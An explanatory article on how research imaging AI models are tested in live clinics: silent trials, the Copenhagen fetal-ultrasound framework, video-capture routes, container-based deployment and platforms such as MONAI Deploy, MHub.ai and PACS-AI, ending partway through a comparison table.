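# Testing image-based medical AI models in live clinics: running research code and fitting clinical work

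## What testing an imaging model in a live clinic involves

A medical imaging model is a computer program that analyses a picture of a patient, such as an X-ray, a retinal photograph or a frame of ultrasound video. Its output may be a diagnosis, an outline around an organ or a grade for image quality. Developers train the model on images that experts have labelled. Inference means running the trained model on an image to get a prediction.

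Most imaging models run only on stored images. A research group scores its model on a collection of old scans and publishes the result. Commercial products often get only a little further. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 with a linked trial. Their method misses any trial that the agency's summary pages do not link to, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be many times higher for registered trials to be common among these devices.

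Hospitals can also try a model much earlier, while it is still a research prototype. In *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting*, Wong, Ngo and colleagues (2024) describe a framework for doing this, which they built in Copenhagen and tried out in fetal ultrasound. How much such a trial can show depends on whether the images are old or new and whether anyone in the room sees the model's output.

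### Stored images, hidden outputs and visible outputs

In a retrospective evaluation, researchers run the model on existing images and compare its predictions with known answers. This is inexpensive, and they can repeat it as often as they like without risk to anyone. It shows how often the model is right on images of that kind and, if the images come from another hospital, whether the model remains accurate there. However, it does not reproduce the conditions of a live clinic, because somebody has already selected the images and converted them to a suitable format, and nobody is waiting for the result.

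A silent trial, or shadow test, runs the model on new patients' images but hides the output from the people treating them. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report one from Toronto in *The silent trial*. Their model used kidney ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.90 on held-back images from the original collection but 0.50 on 523 kidneys from the silent trial. At the team's chosen cut-off, it labelled every kidney in the trial as obstructed.

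Most of the low score came from a difference in file format, though the team first suspected a difference in patients. The new infants were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs and read them back in, the score rose to about 0.85. A retrospective test on the original collection could not have exposed the format problem, because the test images had gone through the same processing as the training images. No clinician had seen the model's output, so it had not affected any child's treatment.

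McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals use silent trials too little and too narrowly. They list workflow integration among the things such a trial can test. A silent trial can test the technical side of integration, meaning whether the images reach the model and whether the prediction is ready in time to be useful. But it can't test whether predictions distract, reassure or mislead clinicians, because clinicians don't see them.

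In a live test, the model processes images as the clinician acquires them, and the clinician sees the output. Researchers can then watch whether people look at the screen, whether they believe the output, and what they do differently. Showing the output also adds risk, because a wrong output can influence care. A few sessions may be enough to find that a tool is unusable, but finding out whether patients do better with it takes a much larger controlled trial.

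### Retinal screening in Thailand

The best-known warning about relying on laboratory accuracy comes from diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Google had developed a deep-learning system that detects the disease in photographs of the back of the eye. In the laboratory, its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) were both above 90%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses in eleven Thai clinics used the system on their patients.

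Nurses took the photographs but mostly could not grade the disease. Beede and colleagues found that they emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and typically had the results one to two weeks later. The new system was meant to give a result while the patient was still at the clinic.

Wong and colleagues, who argue for early testing, report that the system returned no grade for 21% of the images. The developers had set a quality threshold to exclude pictures too poor to support a result, and many photographs from badly lit clinics fell below it. The study's original rules automatically referred patients with ungradable images to an ophthalmologist, which could mean another journey and another day off work. Nurses spent time retaking pictures. The system also had to upload each image for processing elsewhere, so the queue grew where the internet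 connection was slow. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

It is less clear than retellings suggest that the model was wrong to refuse these images. Wong and colleagues describe them as acceptable to human readers. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, is more guarded, noting that some had blurs or dark areas that might hide important anatomy and that clinicians disagree about which images they can grade. She reports that the team changed the protocol rather than the model, so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone sent the patient elsewhere. Much of the harm therefore came from the rule for handling refusals, which a laboratory test of the model would not have covered.

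The technology has since advanced. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later prospective study in a national screening programme, found that the system performed similarly to retina specialists. When the system flagged a patient, it was right 79.2% of the time, against 75.6% for the specialists. Ungradable images have been a more persistent problem. *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Californian screening programme that was still working in its second year to raise the share of images its AI could grade.

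### Deciding where to look

Retinal photographs and CT scans are complete before a model receives them. A CT scanner sends its scan in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images, to the PACS, the hospital archive that stores images and serves them to viewers. A model can retrieve the scan from the PACS and add its result before a radiologist opens the file. Neither the result nor the radiologist's opinion of it can change what the scanner recorded.

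In ultrasound, the operator holds a probe against the skin, and every tilt or slide of the hand changes the picture. The operator freezes and saves a few frames, and the rest are lost. In endoscopy, too, a model can't find a polyp behind a fold of bowel if the camera never faces it. Operators of both have to answer the two questions that Wong and colleagues distinguish, "what am I looking at?" and "where to look at in the first place?", whereas reading a finished scan involves only the first.

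In a live ultrasound test, the operator sees the model's prediction and moves the probe in response, so the next image depends partly on the last prediction. A recorded video can't reproduce this loop because the operator's choices are already fixed, and a silent trial can't because the operator never sees the predictions. Blind sweeps partly avoid this problem. The operator moves the probe along a fixed path without searching for anything, and software looks for useful frames afterwards. *Structure-Augmented Standard Plane Detection with Temporal Aggregation in Blind-Sweep Fetal Ultrasound* (2026) presents a model for such sweeps, which suit places short of skilled sonographers. Ordinary fetal scanning still depends on the operator's skill.

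In a fetal growth scan, the operator looks for standard planes, which are prescribed slices through the head, abdomen or thigh bone (femur) from which clinicians take measurements. *I saw, I conceived, I concluded* (Lin, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) summarises the international criteria for these planes in the last trimester. A head plane must be symmetrical, fill more than half the image and show two brain structures, the thalamus and the cavum septi pellucidi, but not the cerebellum. A femur plane must show both ends of the bone clearly, with the bone at less than 45 degrees to the horizontal.

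Clinicians can't weigh a fetus directly, so they measure the head, abdomen and femur on scans and enter the results into a formula that estimates weight. The measurements depend on how each slice is positioned. A slice that runs obliquely through the abdomen gives too large an outline, and one that misses an end of the femur gives too short a bone. Either error carries through to the estimate, and if the estimate is too high, a fetus that is growing poorly may pass as normal. DTU Compute (2024), the computing department of the Technical University of Denmark, points to considerable variation in scan quality and to evidence that clinicians' expertise correlates with the detection of growth abnormalities.

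The Copenhagen group took a progressive concept bottleneck model (PCBM) into the clinic. Lin and colleagues designed it to judge whether an image is a good standard plane. One network outlines the anatomy it detects. A second uses only the outlined regions to score properties such as symmetry or how clearly the thalamus shows. A third, much smaller network uses those scores to judge the image, so a rejection comes with reasons, such as a missing landmark. To check that the scores came from the right part of the image, the researchers painted over the umbilical vein in an abdominal image. PCBM's score for the vein fell from 0.53 to 0.02, while an older type of concept model without an outlining stage still gave 0.48. The check worked less well for the stomach bubble, where PCBM's average score stayed at 0.54 with the organ painted out. PCBM classified 88.6% of stored images correctly, but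 only 66.5% when each of the eight categories counted equally, because some categories were rare. The whole collection of 2,666 images included 65 good head planes.

In 2024, Wong and colleagues wrote that such models were seldom deployed in the real world. That has since changed in at least one place. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes an AI quality-control system in 34 hospitals in Guizhou, China. Over 36 months, the share of first-trimester scans meeting the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%, but no one has yet shown that this improved the babies' outcomes.

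### The Copenhagen framework and its requirements

Researchers mainly from the Technical University of Denmark and Rigshospitalet, a Copenhagen hospital, published the framework in March 2024. They wanted to make it quick to try an unfinished model with clinicians and revise it based on their reactions. "If things should fail, they should fail early," Wong and colleagues write. The scanner sends live video through its HDMI port to a small computer, which runs the model and shows the results on a tablet beside the scanner. Novices and experts used the system while scanning volunteer patients at Rigshospitalet.

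The framework has two aims besides letting researchers see how accurate a model is in use, and a test can measure success at each.

Research-code compatibility is the extent to which a framework can run research code unchanged and still produce the original outputs. Research code is the software a group wrote to develop and run its own model, and it is usually untidy and hard for outsiders to use. Testers can measure compatibility by counting the changes the code needed and comparing outputs on the same images before and after packaging. The outputs need checking because a change of file format alone made the Toronto kidney model's predictions worthless.

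Workflow integration is how well a tool fits the order, timing, location and attention demands of a clinician's normal work. Measures include the length of an examination, the number of interruptions and how often the clinician has to look away from the scanner. In Thailand, an accurate system fell short on workflow integration. Wong and colleagues name both properties as the framework's focus but score neither.

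They do set out seven design requirements, which map onto the two aims roughly as follows.

| Requirement | What it means in practice | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Video output only | The medical device supplies an HDMI feed and nothing else | Workflow integration, up to a limit |
| Low latency | The system responds to each new frame as fast as it can | Workflow integration |
| Local processing | The whole pipeline can run on a computer in the clinic | Data security; also research-code compatibility, since researchers have less to learn |
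| Wireless display | Results reach a screen without a cable | Workflow integration |
| Optional recording | The system can save video while it makes predictions | Later development of the model |
| Small physical setup | The equipment does not obstruct a busy room | Workflow integration |
| Tolerance of messy code | Ease of use comes before computing efficiency | Research-code compatibility |

The video requirement is a compromise. For security reasons, hospitals often forbid researchers to install unfinished software on medical devices. An HDMI feed requires no installation on the scanner, works with many makes, and leaves the machine unchanged for the clinician. But the results have to appear on a second screen, which limits how well the tool can fit into clinical work.

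Tolerating messy code makes it harder to keep latency low. Engineers usually make a model fast by converting it to a specialised format and streamlining the software around it, but the Copenhagen group wanted to spare researchers that work, so it ran their original code inside containers. A container is an isolated software package that holds a program and everything it depends on, while sharing the core of the host computer's operating system. Two models that need conflicting versions of the same software library can then run on one machine, and the video recording continues if a model crashes. The group measured an added delay of a few hundredths of a second per frame.

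## Getting live images out of a medical device

An ultrasound scanner is a computer, but hospitals often forbid researchers from installing a model on it for security reasons. A scanner holds patients' names and images and is usually connected to the hospital network, and an untested program could leak data or slow the machine during an examination. Even with the hospital's consent, researchers would need the manufacturer's help. Treivase, Gomez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Screen Tracking for Clinical Translation of Live Ultrasound Image Analysis Methods* that changing a scanner's software requires access to the system and separate work for each make, and that there are also commercial obstacles.

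Most scanners don't offer a live stream that an outside program can read. The few ultrasound systems that can stream DICOM frames in real time do so through a proprietary protocol, according to *PRETUS* (Gomez, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022). Researchers therefore work with what the scanner already produces, a picture on a screen and, later, files in an archive.

### Tapping the video output

Many scanners can send a copy of their screen to an external monitor. In a video tap, researchers plug a capture box into that output. The box converts the HDMI signal to USB, and the computer treats the box as a webcam, so ordinary software can read the video. Wong and colleagues bought a commercial box, the Magewell USB Capture Plus, and read it with OpenCV, a free image-processing library. Each frame reaches the program as a grid of pixel values.

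One small program reads frames from the box and broadcasts them to the other programs on the same computer, so the recorder and the model can both use them. A pocket-sized wireless router carries the results to the tablet. If the model crashes, the tablet stops updating, but the scanner keeps working normally.

Capturing the HDMI output is simple, but it loses information. By the time a picture reaches the HDMI port, the scanner has turned the raw echoes into an image for people to view, using the brightness and contrast the operator chose. The raw data stay inside the machine, as do the metadata that a DICOM file carries in its header, such as the patient's identity, the scanner settings and often the physical size of a pixel. A model doesn't need the pixel size if it only recognises a standard plane, but to measure a thigh bone in millimetres it must have the pixel size or work out the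 scale from ruler marks on the screen.

The scanner also draws text, menus and measurement marks on the screen, and these become part of the video image. Developers can crop them out, but a crop that suits one screen layout may cut into the image on another. *Implementing endoscopy video recording in routine clinical practice* (Steinhäuser, Berzin and colleagues, 2025) describes such cleanup at three hospitals that record endoscopies for research. In Dresden, scripts trim the black borders, then find and blur stray text. The cropped frames measure 1080 × 1080 or 1232 × 1048 pixels, depending on the endoscope. The recorder also captures whichever source the staff have selected, so if they switch from the endoscope to an ultrasound probe, it records the ultrasound images. A model running live on the same feed would receive them too.

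Linking the video to a patient takes extra work. Dresden's staff type in each patient's ID. With Boston's main recording system, researchers match videos to patients afterwards by room and start time. The claim that a video tap works with any manufacturer's machine is truer of the cable than of the model, which may need new cropping and checks at every site.

### PRETUS, an earlier platform for ultrasound

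Researchers at King's College London had built a general tool for this job before the Copenhagen framework appeared. PRETUS, short for Plugin-based Real Time UltraSound, came out of iFIND, a project to collect data and test methods in more than 500 pregnant patients. The core program does little more than load plug-ins, which are small separate programs, and pass images between them. A typical chain has one plug-in to capture the scanner's video, another to detect standard planes and a third to display the result.

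The capture plug-in converts each frame to 256-level greyscale. This is adequate for ordinary ultrasound, which is already grey, but it discards the colours scanners use to show blood flow.

Live video can also arrive faster than a model can process it. Suppose a scanner sends 30 frames a second and the model can handle ten. If the program queued every frame, after one minute the operator would be seeing results for images 40 seconds old. PRETUS avoids this delay by dropping frames. When a plug-in finishes one image, it moves to the newest available.

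Gomez and colleagues tested the arrangement on a 2015 laptop by replaying a 15-minute recording and adding an artificial pause to one of three plug-ins. A 200-millisecond pause slowed that plug-in from 20 frames a second to about four. The other two stayed at 20 as long as they took their images straight from the video. When the researchers chained the plug-ins so that each waited for the one before, all three dropped to about four. A delay in one step therefore slows only the steps that depend on it. The Copenhagen framework follows the same principle and sends the model the latest frame.

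Gomez and colleagues consider it unfeasible for an operator to switch between displays during a scan, so PRETUS shows the live image and the results together in one window, while the Copenhagen group accepted a separate tablet. PRETUS takes a little more work for the researcher, who has to wrap the model in a C++ plug-in, though the model itself can stay in Python. It can replay recordings at their original speed, so a team can rehearse a session before working with a patient.

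### Putting a computer between the endoscope and the monitor

In endoscopy, a camera at the tip of a flexible tube sends video to a processor, which displays it on the doctor's monitor. A side tap works here too. *Clinical evaluation of a real-time artificial intelligence-based polyp detection system* describes EndoVigilant, a product that takes a video feed from the endoscopy system and shows its output on a second monitor. It processes the feed with a latency of 33–50 ms. However, the doctor can't easily study the second monitor while using the first to steer the endoscope.

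The in-line route solves this by placing the computer in the path between processor and monitor, where it can draw on the picture that the doctor is already watching. Krenzer, Banck and colleagues (2023), in *A Real-Time Polyp-Detection System with Clinical Application in Colonoscopy*, describe a prototype of this kind from Würzburg in Germany. Its software runs three jobs side by side:

1. The capture job takes in a frame every 20 ms, the rate of a common Olympus processor, and hands copies to the other two.
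2. The AI job crops the black borders from its copy, looks for polyps and returns the coordinates of a box around each one.
3. The display job draws the most recent boxes on the newest frame and sends it to the monitor at once, without waiting for the AI.

Because of this separation, a slow model delays the boxes but not the picture. Krenzer and colleagues measured the delay by streaming a recorded colonoscopy into the prototype. With a fast graphics card, the AI took 19.5 ms per frame on average, and a box appeared two frames (40 ms) after the image it belonged to. With a cheap older card, the AI took 306.7 ms and the box came 16 frames (320 ms) late. By then the camera had moved, and in their example the polyp lay mostly outside its box.

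An earlier version had already worked in real clinics. *Pilot study of a new freely available computer-aided polyp detection system* (Lux, Banck and colleagues, 2022) reports on 41 colonoscopies at four centres, with four types of video processor and about €2,880 of off-the-shelf hardware per system. The Würzburg group has since collected more than 9,000 videos, according to Steinhäuser and colleagues. So an in-line computer can run in routine practice, but it is harder to judge how often it interrupts the picture, because Lux and colleagues analysed only complete recordings and may therefore have left out examinations in which the system broke down.

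That missing number matters because an in-line fault can affect the patient. A side tap failure only deprives the doctor of some advice, but if an in-line computer fails, the doctor may lose the picture while the endoscope is inside the bowel, perhaps while cutting out a polyp. A black screen is obvious, but a frozen frame can briefly pass for a live one, and a lagging picture makes the doctor's hand movements appear late. Running the AI and the display as separate jobs protects against a slow model, but not if the whole computer crashes.

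An in-line system therefore needs a bypass that carries the original video to the monitor even when the AI has stopped. Krenzer and colleagues mention a second monitor, fed directly by the processor, as a fallback. This keeps the video available, but the doctor has to notice the fault and look at the other monitor.

Commercial products go further. GI Genius, the first AI device for colonoscopy on the market, splits the video as soon as it enters. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh, who work for its manufacturer, report in *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* (2023) that an unaltered copy reaches the output in 1.52 microseconds. The AI works on a second copy for about 10 ms, and the device adds any marker to the next frame. SKOUT, a rival device, has a button that switches the monitor to a bypass feed, according to its entry in AccessGUDID, the US device register. The doctor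 knows when to press it because a red cross replaces the green status light on the screen when video processing fails, according to the regulatory summary reposted in Innolitics' *SKOUT system* (2025).

A research prototype also needs a video path that bypasses the model's software, a quick way to switch to it, and a visible warning when something goes wrong. The path should keep working if the computer loses power, since a splitter inside the computer may lose power too.

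US regulators also require tests for subtler faults. Under the rule for such devices in the Federal Register (2023), manufacturers must compare images pixel by pixel to find any loss of quality, and measure the delay to the live video separately from the delay caused by drawing markers. For GI Genius, an FDA document reposted by Innolitics gives acceptance limits of 5.75 ms for the video and 120 ms for the markers. The video limit is much stricter because the doctor steers by the video. The Würzburg prototype would, in a rough comparison, meet the marker limit with its fast card but not with its slow one.

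### Filming the screen

A camera can capture images from the scanner's screen without a cable. Treivase and colleagues, also at King's College London, tried this with ultrasound. They attached four coloured markers to the screen and filmed it from about where the sonographer's eyes would be. The screen looks skewed from that position, so the software has to straighten the picture before a model can use it.

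The software straightens the camera image in two steps. First, a neural network finds the markers in the image. The software then calculates the projective transformation, the mathematical rule that maps a flat rectangle to its skewed appearance, and applies it in reverse. The method needs four markers because the transformation has eight unknown values and each marker supplies two coordinates. If a marker is hidden or the network misses it, the software can't produce a straightened image for that moment.

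The software found all four markers in 91% of 296 test images, and in 98% when the camera was no more than 60 degrees off to the side. It took about 88 ms to straighten an image on a laptop (11 images a second), not including the time to run a medical model. The estimated corners were off by 3.5 mm on average. The overlap between the outline of the ultrasound picture and the original scored 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, but results were worse on one side because of reflections from a window.

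A model that recognises standard planes might tolerate errors of that size, but they are more worrying for measurements, because a stretched image gives a wrong length. Treivase and colleagues did not test either use. They built only the capture stage, though they hoped eventually to show the results over the scanner's screen through an augmented-reality headset, which would remove the need for a second display. For now the method looks most useful where a machine has no video output or the hospital won't allow anyone to plug into it.

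### Collecting images from the archive

The archive route uses finished images rather than the scanner's video. *A DICOM Framework for Machine Learning and Processing Pipelines* (Kathiravelu, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes Niffler, an open-source system they built for this at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The scanner sends each image to the PACS as usual, and the PACS forwards a copy to a research server. There Niffler reads the header, selects images of the right type and body part, and passes them to the model. Over two years it received images from 715 scanners at 12 sites, up to 350 gigabytes a day.

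Unlike a video tap, this route gives the model the stored image without a screen layout around it, and keeps the header, which identifies the patient and scanner. In one trial, Niffler fed X-rays to a model that looks for vena cava filters, small metal traps that doctors place in the body's largest vein to catch blood clots. The model classified 96.0% of 989 images correctly.

It was slow, though. Kathiravelu and colleagues timed the process from when the scanner acquired an image to when the model processed it. They report an average of 20 minutes in their results but "up to 20 min" in their discussion. Both could be true only if nearly every image took the same time, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

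The Niffler paper attributes the delay to the network and to the step that reads the headers, which runs every ten minutes by default. An image arriving at a random moment would wait about five minutes on average for the next run and never more than ten, so the timer can't explain all of a 20-minute delay. Users can also set the step to run as soon as an image arrives. The delay is thus a 2021 result from one hospital network's setup, and DICOM itself does not impose it. Measurements of the delay can also be wrong, because the starting time comes from the scanner's clock, and Niffler found five scanners whose clocks were wrong.

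A delay of minutes may be acceptable for an X-ray that will wait in a radiologist's queue, but it is too long for guiding an ultrasound operator who is moving the probe. A faster network would not be enough, because the archive never receives the frames the operator doesn't save, and a model would need those to help find the right view.

Failure is less serious here because the scan is complete and a radiologist can still read it without the model. The main technical risk is that heavy requests slow the archive for everyone else. Emory set its PACS to hold back the researchers' bulk downloads when clinical demand was high. Niffler did not yet return results to the clinical systems, so a hospital would have had to build that link for radiologists to see them.

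### Comparing the routes

For a first live test in fetal ultrasound, the video tap is the most sensible choice. It delivers every frame the operator sees, and a crash takes away only the model's advice. The in-line route is worthwhile when the output must appear on the main screen and the team can build and test a proper bypass. For CT scans and X-rays, the archive supplies better data and the wait usually matters less. The times below were measured between different start and end points, so they show the scale of each delay but are not comparable enough for a close ranking.

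| Route | Access needed | Information kept | Speed | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video tap | A spare video output | The screen picture, graphics included; no metadata | 33–50 ms to process the feed in EndoVigilant | The second screen stops; the medical device carries on |
| In-line computer | The cable between processor and monitor | The screen picture, graphics included; no metadata | Boxes 40 ms late with a fast graphics card, 320 ms with a slow one | The doctor can lose the picture mid-procedure unless a bypass takes over |
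| Camera | A clear view of the screen and four markers on it | The screen picture, with some distortion and reflections | 88 ms per image before the model starts | No result; the scanner carries on |
| Archive | Permission to receive images from the PACS | Stored images with metadata; no unsaved frames | About 20 minutes from scanner to model in Niffler (2021) | The result is late or missing; the scan is already complete |

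## Running research code unchanged inside containers

A video tap sends frames to an ordinary computer, which runs the model on them. In an early test, the model is usually research code, typically a folder of Python scripts that works on its author's machine and depends on particular versions of many libraries. The Copenhagen group put such code in a container unchanged and built three more containers to handle the video, the recording and the display.

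The model's own code stays unchanged, but someone has to write a Dockerfile, the instructions Docker uses to build the container. Someone also has to write an adapter, a short program that accepts a frame, passes it to the model and returns the answer.

### One frame's path through the system

Suppose the operator's probe has just reached the fetal head. In the design that Wong and colleagues describe, the new frame takes this path:

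1. The broadcaster reads the frame from the capture box and sends it out over a websocket, a network connection that stays open so that one program can push data to others as soon as it has them.
2. The recorder listens to the websocket and adds the frame to an MP4 file, which the group can use later to improve the model.
3. The web server listens too. When the model is ready for another image, the web server sends it the latest frame.
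4. The inference engine, the container that holds the research code, runs the model and sends back a prediction.
5. The web server puts the result on a web page, which the tablet beside the scanner shows in its browser.

Like PRETUS, the framework skips to the newest frame when the model falls behind. On the small computer that the group used in the clinic, one prediction took about 1.2 seconds, so most frames are recorded but not analyzed by the model. With stored video, however, researchers can process many frames at once, as Wong, Ngo and colleagues note in *Deployment of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024), the first version of their paper.

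Because the results are on a web page, several screens can show them at once. Wong and colleagues suggest using this to collect reactions from patients as well as operators.

Researchers can also reprogram the web server to suit a slow model, for example by having it request a prediction only when the operator freezes the picture. This saves a lot of computing, but the model can't help the operator find the right view, because the operator freezes the picture only after the search is over. Heavy computation that isn't urgent can run on a remote server with a graphics processor (GPU).

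### What isolation buys

Docker relies on two features of the Linux operating system to keep containers apart. Namespaces prevent a program in one container from seeing or affecting programs in another. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time each container can use. Each container also has its own files and software libraries, so a model that needs a version of Python from 2018 can run beside one that needs a version from 2025.

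Researchers can also skip exporting the model, because the Copenhagen engine runs their original scripts. Many deployment tools need a network in a format such as ONNX or TorchScript, which stores it as a set of operations that can run without the original Python program. But a research pipeline may consist of several networks with ordinary code between them that crops images or applies thresholds. To export it, researchers would have to convert each network, rewrite the code in between and check that the results had not changed.

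Intel's *Get Started*, a guide to deploying a polyp detector for endoscopy, instead uses a single Python service to capture the frames, run the model and draw the results. The model must already be in the format of OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models quickly. Using one service avoids passing images between containers, but an error that stops the service also stops the capture and the display.

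In the Copenhagen design, if an error stops the model, the other three containers keep running. Docker Compose, a tool that starts and manages a group of containers from one configuration file, can then restart the failed container automatically. But if the broadcaster fails, neither the recorder nor the model receives any video, and if the computer fails, everything stops except the scanner. Docker also sets no memory limit by default, so unless the team sets one, a model that keeps taking more memory can leave too little for the other containers.

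Some projects need several models in sequence, such as one that finds the fetal head and another that measures it. Production systems often coordinate these steps with a workflow manager like Apache Airflow, which runs tasks in a set order and tracks them. Wong and colleagues decided against using one because it makes unnecessary work for researchers who only want to try out a prototype. In their framework, researchers add an engine container for each additional model and program the order by hand in the web server. This is quick for two models but becomes hard to maintain as the number grows, and the team has to write its own error handling.

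### A crash in the middle of a scan

Suppose a group wants to test a 2019 model that runs only on version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, while everything else on the computer needs newer software. A researcher writes a Dockerfile that installs the old versions, copies in the scripts and the trained model, and starts the adapter. A setting in the Docker Compose file makes Docker restart the engine if it stops. Wong and colleagues report no crash during their clinic sessions.

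After the model has run for ten minutes, the operator switches the scanner to a split-screen view that the researchers never tested. The cropping code produces an empty image, and the program exits with an error. The table covers the case where the operator soon returns to the normal view and the old model takes 15 seconds to load.

| Moment | Inside the computer | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
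| Before the crash | The engine answers about every 1.2 seconds | A live picture on the scanner and a regularly updated result on the tablet |
| The crash | The engine exits; the recorder carries on | A normal scanner picture; the tablet stays on its last result, "standard head plane" |
| 0.1 seconds later | Docker starts the engine again | No change |
| The next 15 seconds | The engine loads its libraries and the model | A live scanner picture beside an old result on the tablet |
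| The model is ready | The web server sends the newest frame and skips those from the gap | The old result, for about another second |
| The first new answer | The web server updates the page | A result that again follows the scan, about a second behind |

The crash does little harm, and the recording will help the researchers find the frame that caused it. The old result is more worrying, because the operator may have moved on to the abdomen during those 15 seconds while the tablet still shows a head plane as approved. Wong and colleagues don't describe what their tablet shows while the engine is down, but a simple web page would keep the last result until a new one arrived. A safer page would show the age of each result and replace it with "no prediction" after two or three seconds without a new one.

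According to Docker's *Start containers automatically*, containers don't restart by default, and a restart policy takes effect only when a container exits. If the model hangs, or the adapter catches an error and keeps running without producing any more predictions, the container hasn't exited, so Docker doesn't restart it. The web server therefore needs its own time limit for answers and a way to restart an engine that exceeds it.

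If the operator stayed in the split-screen view, the engine would load for 15 seconds, crash on its first frame and start loading again. The tablet would get no new prediction until the operator returned to the normal view and the engine finished loading. A program that crashes within ten seconds of starting can leave longer gaps. Docker's source code sets a delay of 100 milliseconds before the first restart and doubles it after each such crash, up to one minute. The delay resets once a container has run for at least ten seconds.

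The documentation is also unclear about programs that fail soon after starting. Docker says a restart policy applies only once a container has been up for at least ten seconds, but in an example on the same page, Docker restarts a container that exits after five. A team can find out what happens by replaying a recorded scan and crashing the model on purpose.

### MONAI Deploy and a prostate model

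The Copenhagen framework packages models for live video. Other projects package them for stored images, so that the model receives DICOM files from the archive and its results go back to the software radiologists already use. These projects provide more ready-made parts than the Copenhagen framework but require the researcher to describe the model in a standard way.

MONAI is an open-source project for medical imaging AI, and MONAI Deploy is the part that moves models into hospitals. MONAI's *Your model, packaged for the clinic* describes its package format, the MONAI Application Package, as a container that takes in DICOM images, runs the model and produces DICOM results. Developers build the application from "operators", many supplied by MONAI, that each do one job, such as choosing the right images, running a network or writing the output file. A researcher can use any model made with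 PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, but has to wrap it in an operator. Separate MONAI programs exchange images with the hospital's systems and send each scan to the right package.

Harmon, Tetreault and colleagues (2025), in *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI*, used this system at the US National Institutes of Health. Their model outlines the prostate and marks suspicious areas inside it. It needs three kinds of MRI image from the same examination, one showing anatomy and two showing how water moves through the tissue.

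A radiologist selected the three sets of images in the PACS and sent them to a destination set up for the model. One operator identified each set, another outlined the prostate, and a third ran five versions of the lesion model and combined their outputs. The results went back to the PACS as coloured overlays and as outlines that other medical software could read. In the first phase of the study, 57 of 58 runs succeeded, with a median processing time of 33 seconds. The other run stopped without returning a result because the examination lacked one of the three sets. In the second phase, all 40 runs succeeded, and the radiologist could load the model's outlines into biopsy-planning software and accept, change or reject them.

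This took much more work than wrapping the original scripts. The team had trained the model with an earlier NVIDIA toolkit and first had to convert it to MONAI. They then built the operators, including custom ones to write the results. They also wrote text-matching rules to recognise each set of images by its name. A hospital that names its images differently would have to adjust these rules. Employees of NVIDIA and Philips, which makes the PACS, were among the authors, and a small university group may not have that kind of help.

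### MHub.ai and a common command

*MHub.ai* (Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 30 published models that all run with the same Docker command. Users change only the model's name, the folder of DICOM images and the folder for the results. To demonstrate this, the researchers ran three independently developed lung models on CT scans from 422 patients without converting any files by hand.

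The original model code still runs inside each container. MHub.ai adds software around it that sorts the DICOM files, converts them to the format the model expects and converts the results back. Its developers provide 18 reusable modules for such jobs. The person contributing a model has to supply the rest:

- a Dockerfile that starts from MHub.ai's shared base and includes the trained model, so that the container does not need to download it at every start;
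- a wrapper module that calls the original code;
- a workflow file that lists the processing steps in order;
- a description of the model's purpose, training data, performance and limits, in a fixed format;
- sample images with the expected output, so that others can check that the model still works.

MHub.ai's tutorial on packaging a simple example takes 90 minutes. A research pipeline with undocumented settings would probably take much longer to package, and Nürnberg and colleagues acknowledge the extra effort as a limitation. Once a model is packaged, other hospitals can run it without contacting its authors. But MHub.ai processes folders of finished images, so it would not help an ultrasound operator during a scan.

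### PACS-AI and porting by an AI agent

PACS-AI is more closely integrated into the hospital's daily work. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that six Canadian institutions have installed it. The platform checks the PACS for new examinations, usually every 60 seconds, copies the suitable ones to a local server and starts the right models. Clinicians see the results in a viewer and can rate them there.

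Each model has a manifest, a structured file that specifies which images the model accepts, which container to run and what form the results take. The model also needs a "Model Facts" label that describes its intended use and known weaknesses. Adding a model does not require changes to the platform's own code. The Montreal Heart Institute was already using one model on X-ray videos of the heart's arteries, and adding a second for the same videos required only a configuration change.

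A new model usually needs an adapter too. Kadoury and colleagues have released instructions for a large language model to write both the manifest and the adapter, which a person then reviews. They give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the first draft works or how long the review takes. The review is also harder than checking that the program runs, because an adapter that scales the pixel values incorrectly may run without errors and still give the model a distorted image.

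An agent also can't supply files that the original researchers left out. Kadoury and colleagues checked every model in their collection and found that some trained models were missing. The heart-ultrasound packages did not build properly because they lacked, among other things, the component that recognises which view of the heart an image shows. One label gave the wrong type of scan. None of the affected models had reached clinical display.

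PACS-AI also reports failures more openly than a simple web page would. If a model didn't run, the list of examinations shows the reason, such as an unsupported view or a lack of memory, so a clinician can tell a failed run from a normal result. The same approach would suit the Copenhagen tablet.

| System | What goes in and comes out | What the researcher still writes |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen framework | Live video in; a web page out | A Dockerfile, an adapter, the display of the results, and the order of steps if there are several models |
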